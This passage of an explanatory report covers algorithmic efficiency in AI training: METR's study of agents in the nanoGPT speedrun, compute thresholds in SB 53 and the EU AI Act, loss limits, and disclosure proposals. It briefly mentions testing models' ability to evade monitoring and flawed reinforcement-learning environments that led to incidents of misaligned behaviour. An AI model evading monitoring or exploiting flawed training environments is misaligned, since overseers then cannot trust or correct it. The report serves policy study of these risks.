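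Between May 2024 and mid-2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* gives the total speed-up as 33-fold. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted techniques 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from catching up with existing research. But invention has become more common, accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones.

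Those 77 records made training 31 times faster in 22 months, or about 6.5 times faster a year. Part of the speed-up came from using the chips better without reducing the number of operations, so A would have risen more slowly. METR cites two analyses, both going back to GPT-2's original training in 2019, that found efficiency in FLOP had improved by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

The official history credits AI agents with four of the 77 records, each shared with a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate. In one case, an agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since many recent human records were of similar depth. METR also didn't know how many failed attempts preceded the agents' records or how much compute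 the agents used.

To measure the agents' contribution more directly, METR ran six AI models on the contest, starting from the 78th record of 85.56 seconds. It estimated from interviews with two leading contestants and an AI's assessment of past records that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR then looked for each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people would achieve more for the same money.

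The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000 after more than $10,000 of spending. For $3,000, a person would be expected to make training about 1.2% faster. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR concluded that agents working alone were not dramatically speeding up progress on the contest. METR did not settle how much agents might help people.

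Some other results are stronger. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two agents spend two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and restricts changes mostly to the optimiser (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). They made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 hours of chip time. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect also compared newer models from a starting point of 3,290 steps, against a human record of 2,600. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of that gap and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%.

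That is a large improvement between models, but a model may have learned the later records from its training data. Its developer may also have trained it on the contest. METR notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it does this.

Even a real improvement in the contest may not help much in frontier training. MAI-2 Base uses 80 billion parameters per token, about 650 times as many as the contest's original model has in total. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the contest to measure algorithmic progress, but also emphasises that new algorithms tend to help more as compute grows. A contest at a fixed small scale can't measure this effect, and it also rewards tricks that help only small models. Some ideas do transfer to large models, such as Muon, an optimiser that began as the contest's third record and was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and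 Kimi K2.

A run of deep, agent-made records would therefore be a good reason to ask companies whether their own research has sped up, but an analyst couldn't convert it into a value of A for a frontier model.

### How legal thresholds lose their force

Two laws use training compute to identify models that need extra scrutiny. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP.

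Efficiency gains weaken both thresholds. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 1e26 FLOP today. At the 2.8-fold annual improvement estimated from pretraining loss, it would take 1e25 FLOP after 27 months. It would take that little after 15 months at sixfold a year, and after 10 months at 16-fold a year, the median for catch-up progress. The catch-up rate is usually the most relevant, because regulators want to know how soon other developers could reproduce an ability that already exists.

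California's SB 53 threshold already misses many strong models. McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the law's definition. Anthropic's preferred threshold of 1e25 FLOP would match the EU's, but if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the change would offset only 15 months of progress.

MAI-2 Base is probably another example. A GB200 chip can perform about 2.5e15 16-bit operations per second, so at 30% utilisation Microsoft's 38-day run would come to

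16,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.30 × 3.3e6 = 4e25 FLOP

With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the total would be 1.3e26 FLOP, just above California's threshold. But even 4e25 FLOP would imply about 83 trillion training tokens, over five times as many as were used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the true figure may well be lower.

A legislature could divide the threshold by A each year, much as governments adjust payments for inflation, but the rate is hard to choose. After two years, a threshold of 1e26 would fall to 1.1e25 with threefold annual growth and 3.9e23 with 16-fold growth. Both laws allow slower, more deliberate changes. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold and designate models below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the SB 53 definitions every year, starting in 2027.

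### Limits on loss and tests of capability

Pachocki proposes limits that efficiency improvements wouldn't weaken. Developers would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss, or past limits on other measures, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. A model with a loss of 0.70 would be treated the same whether it was trained with 1e26 FLOP or 1e25.

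With the recent acceleration, such a limit would apply much sooner. Going from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 takes five or six months at the pace METR measured after February 2026, compared with about three years at the earlier pace.

Kaplan objects that limiting loss alone would restrict the wrong models. IT之家 points out that GPT-4.5 would hit a limit before the more capable o3. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports the objections that a developer could evade the limit at almost no cost by making its measured loss look worse, and that it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

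Another problem with limiting pretraining, Lorica reports, is that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train. An analyst would see a flat trend during the pause and then a jump when it ended, as the companies applied what they had learned.

Kaplan instead proposes that companies test finished models with an index such as the ECI, test how well models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and companies would wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety and security work, and Amodei wants a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

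This package's weakness is that several parts depend on judgement. Somebody has to decide which benchmarks belong in the index and what counts as safety work. Anthropic currently makes the second decision for itself, as Tech Trenches complains. The two approaches could also be combined.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required new safety tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. The 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger and added one for six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, the fourfold trigger requires tests about every five months. At the 640-fold annual growth implied by a 1.9-fold speed-up of Anthropic's index, it would require them about every two and a half months.

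| Trigger | Responds to better pretraining methods? | Responds to better reinforcement learning? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | No | Auditors with access to records of chip use |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | No | Whoever runs a shared test |
| Capability index | Yes | Yes | Anyone who can test the model |
| Effective compute | Yes | Only if calculated from finished models | The developer, or evaluators with its scaling data |

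Effective compute is attractive as a trigger for testing because the tests come sooner when research speeds up. But it depends on the developer's own reference curve, so an outsider can't verify it from a released model.

### What developers would have to disclose

Microsoft's loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base provided the first comparison of this kind between laboratories. Suleyman's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, came within two weeks of OpenAI's publication and about two months after Microsoft had finished pretraining. If OpenAI published the pretraining compute of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model, which has a similar loss, and Microsoft confirmed the figure for MAI-2 Base, outsiders could calculate a direct efficiency ratio between the companies. The ratio wouldn't show that Microsoft had independently matched OpenAI's methods, though, because Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual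 property until 2032.

Microsoft has published one efficiency comparison, with a different rival, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, the company says its pretraining used FLOP 4 to 12 times as efficiently as that model's. This is a threefold range, and Microsoft chose which model to compare against.

A reliable public alarm would need at least three kinds of information from developers.

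Developers should separately report the FLOP used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, and should also report any teacher model. Exact figures would make the test much more sensitive. In the earlier trend test example, removing errors in the compute estimates would lower the alarm threshold for a single model from 6.3-fold to 3.6-fold.

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how verification could work. A company would log all its chip use, publish a breakdown by purpose every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. Dean and Larsen think additional safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat.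 Their breakdown covers a whole company and counts chip-hours, so detecting an efficiency gain would also require totals for each model and conversion to FLOP.

Every developer would measure its base models' loss on a shared private test set and report it in bits per byte. The test set should include both ordinary prose and code, and an independent organisation should hold it so that nobody can train on it. Secrecy is now a weaker objection, since OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all published losses. Mowshowitz had worried that securities rules might prevent Anthropic from publishing its losses until 14 December, after its stock-market listing, but Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December.

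Developers already compare old and new training recipes at several scales for their own use. These comparisons would show whether a gain was a one-off step or a steeper curve. A developer could publish A at 1e22, 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP without revealing the recipe, and an auditor could check the runs behind the figures. Competitors would still learn how large the gain was, and might decide that the method was worth searching for.

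If that is too sensitive to publish, the developer could show the comparison to an embedded evaluator who has the right to announce a large gain without explaining it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Evaluators who received the ladder results before a large training run began would have them one to eight months before the model's release.
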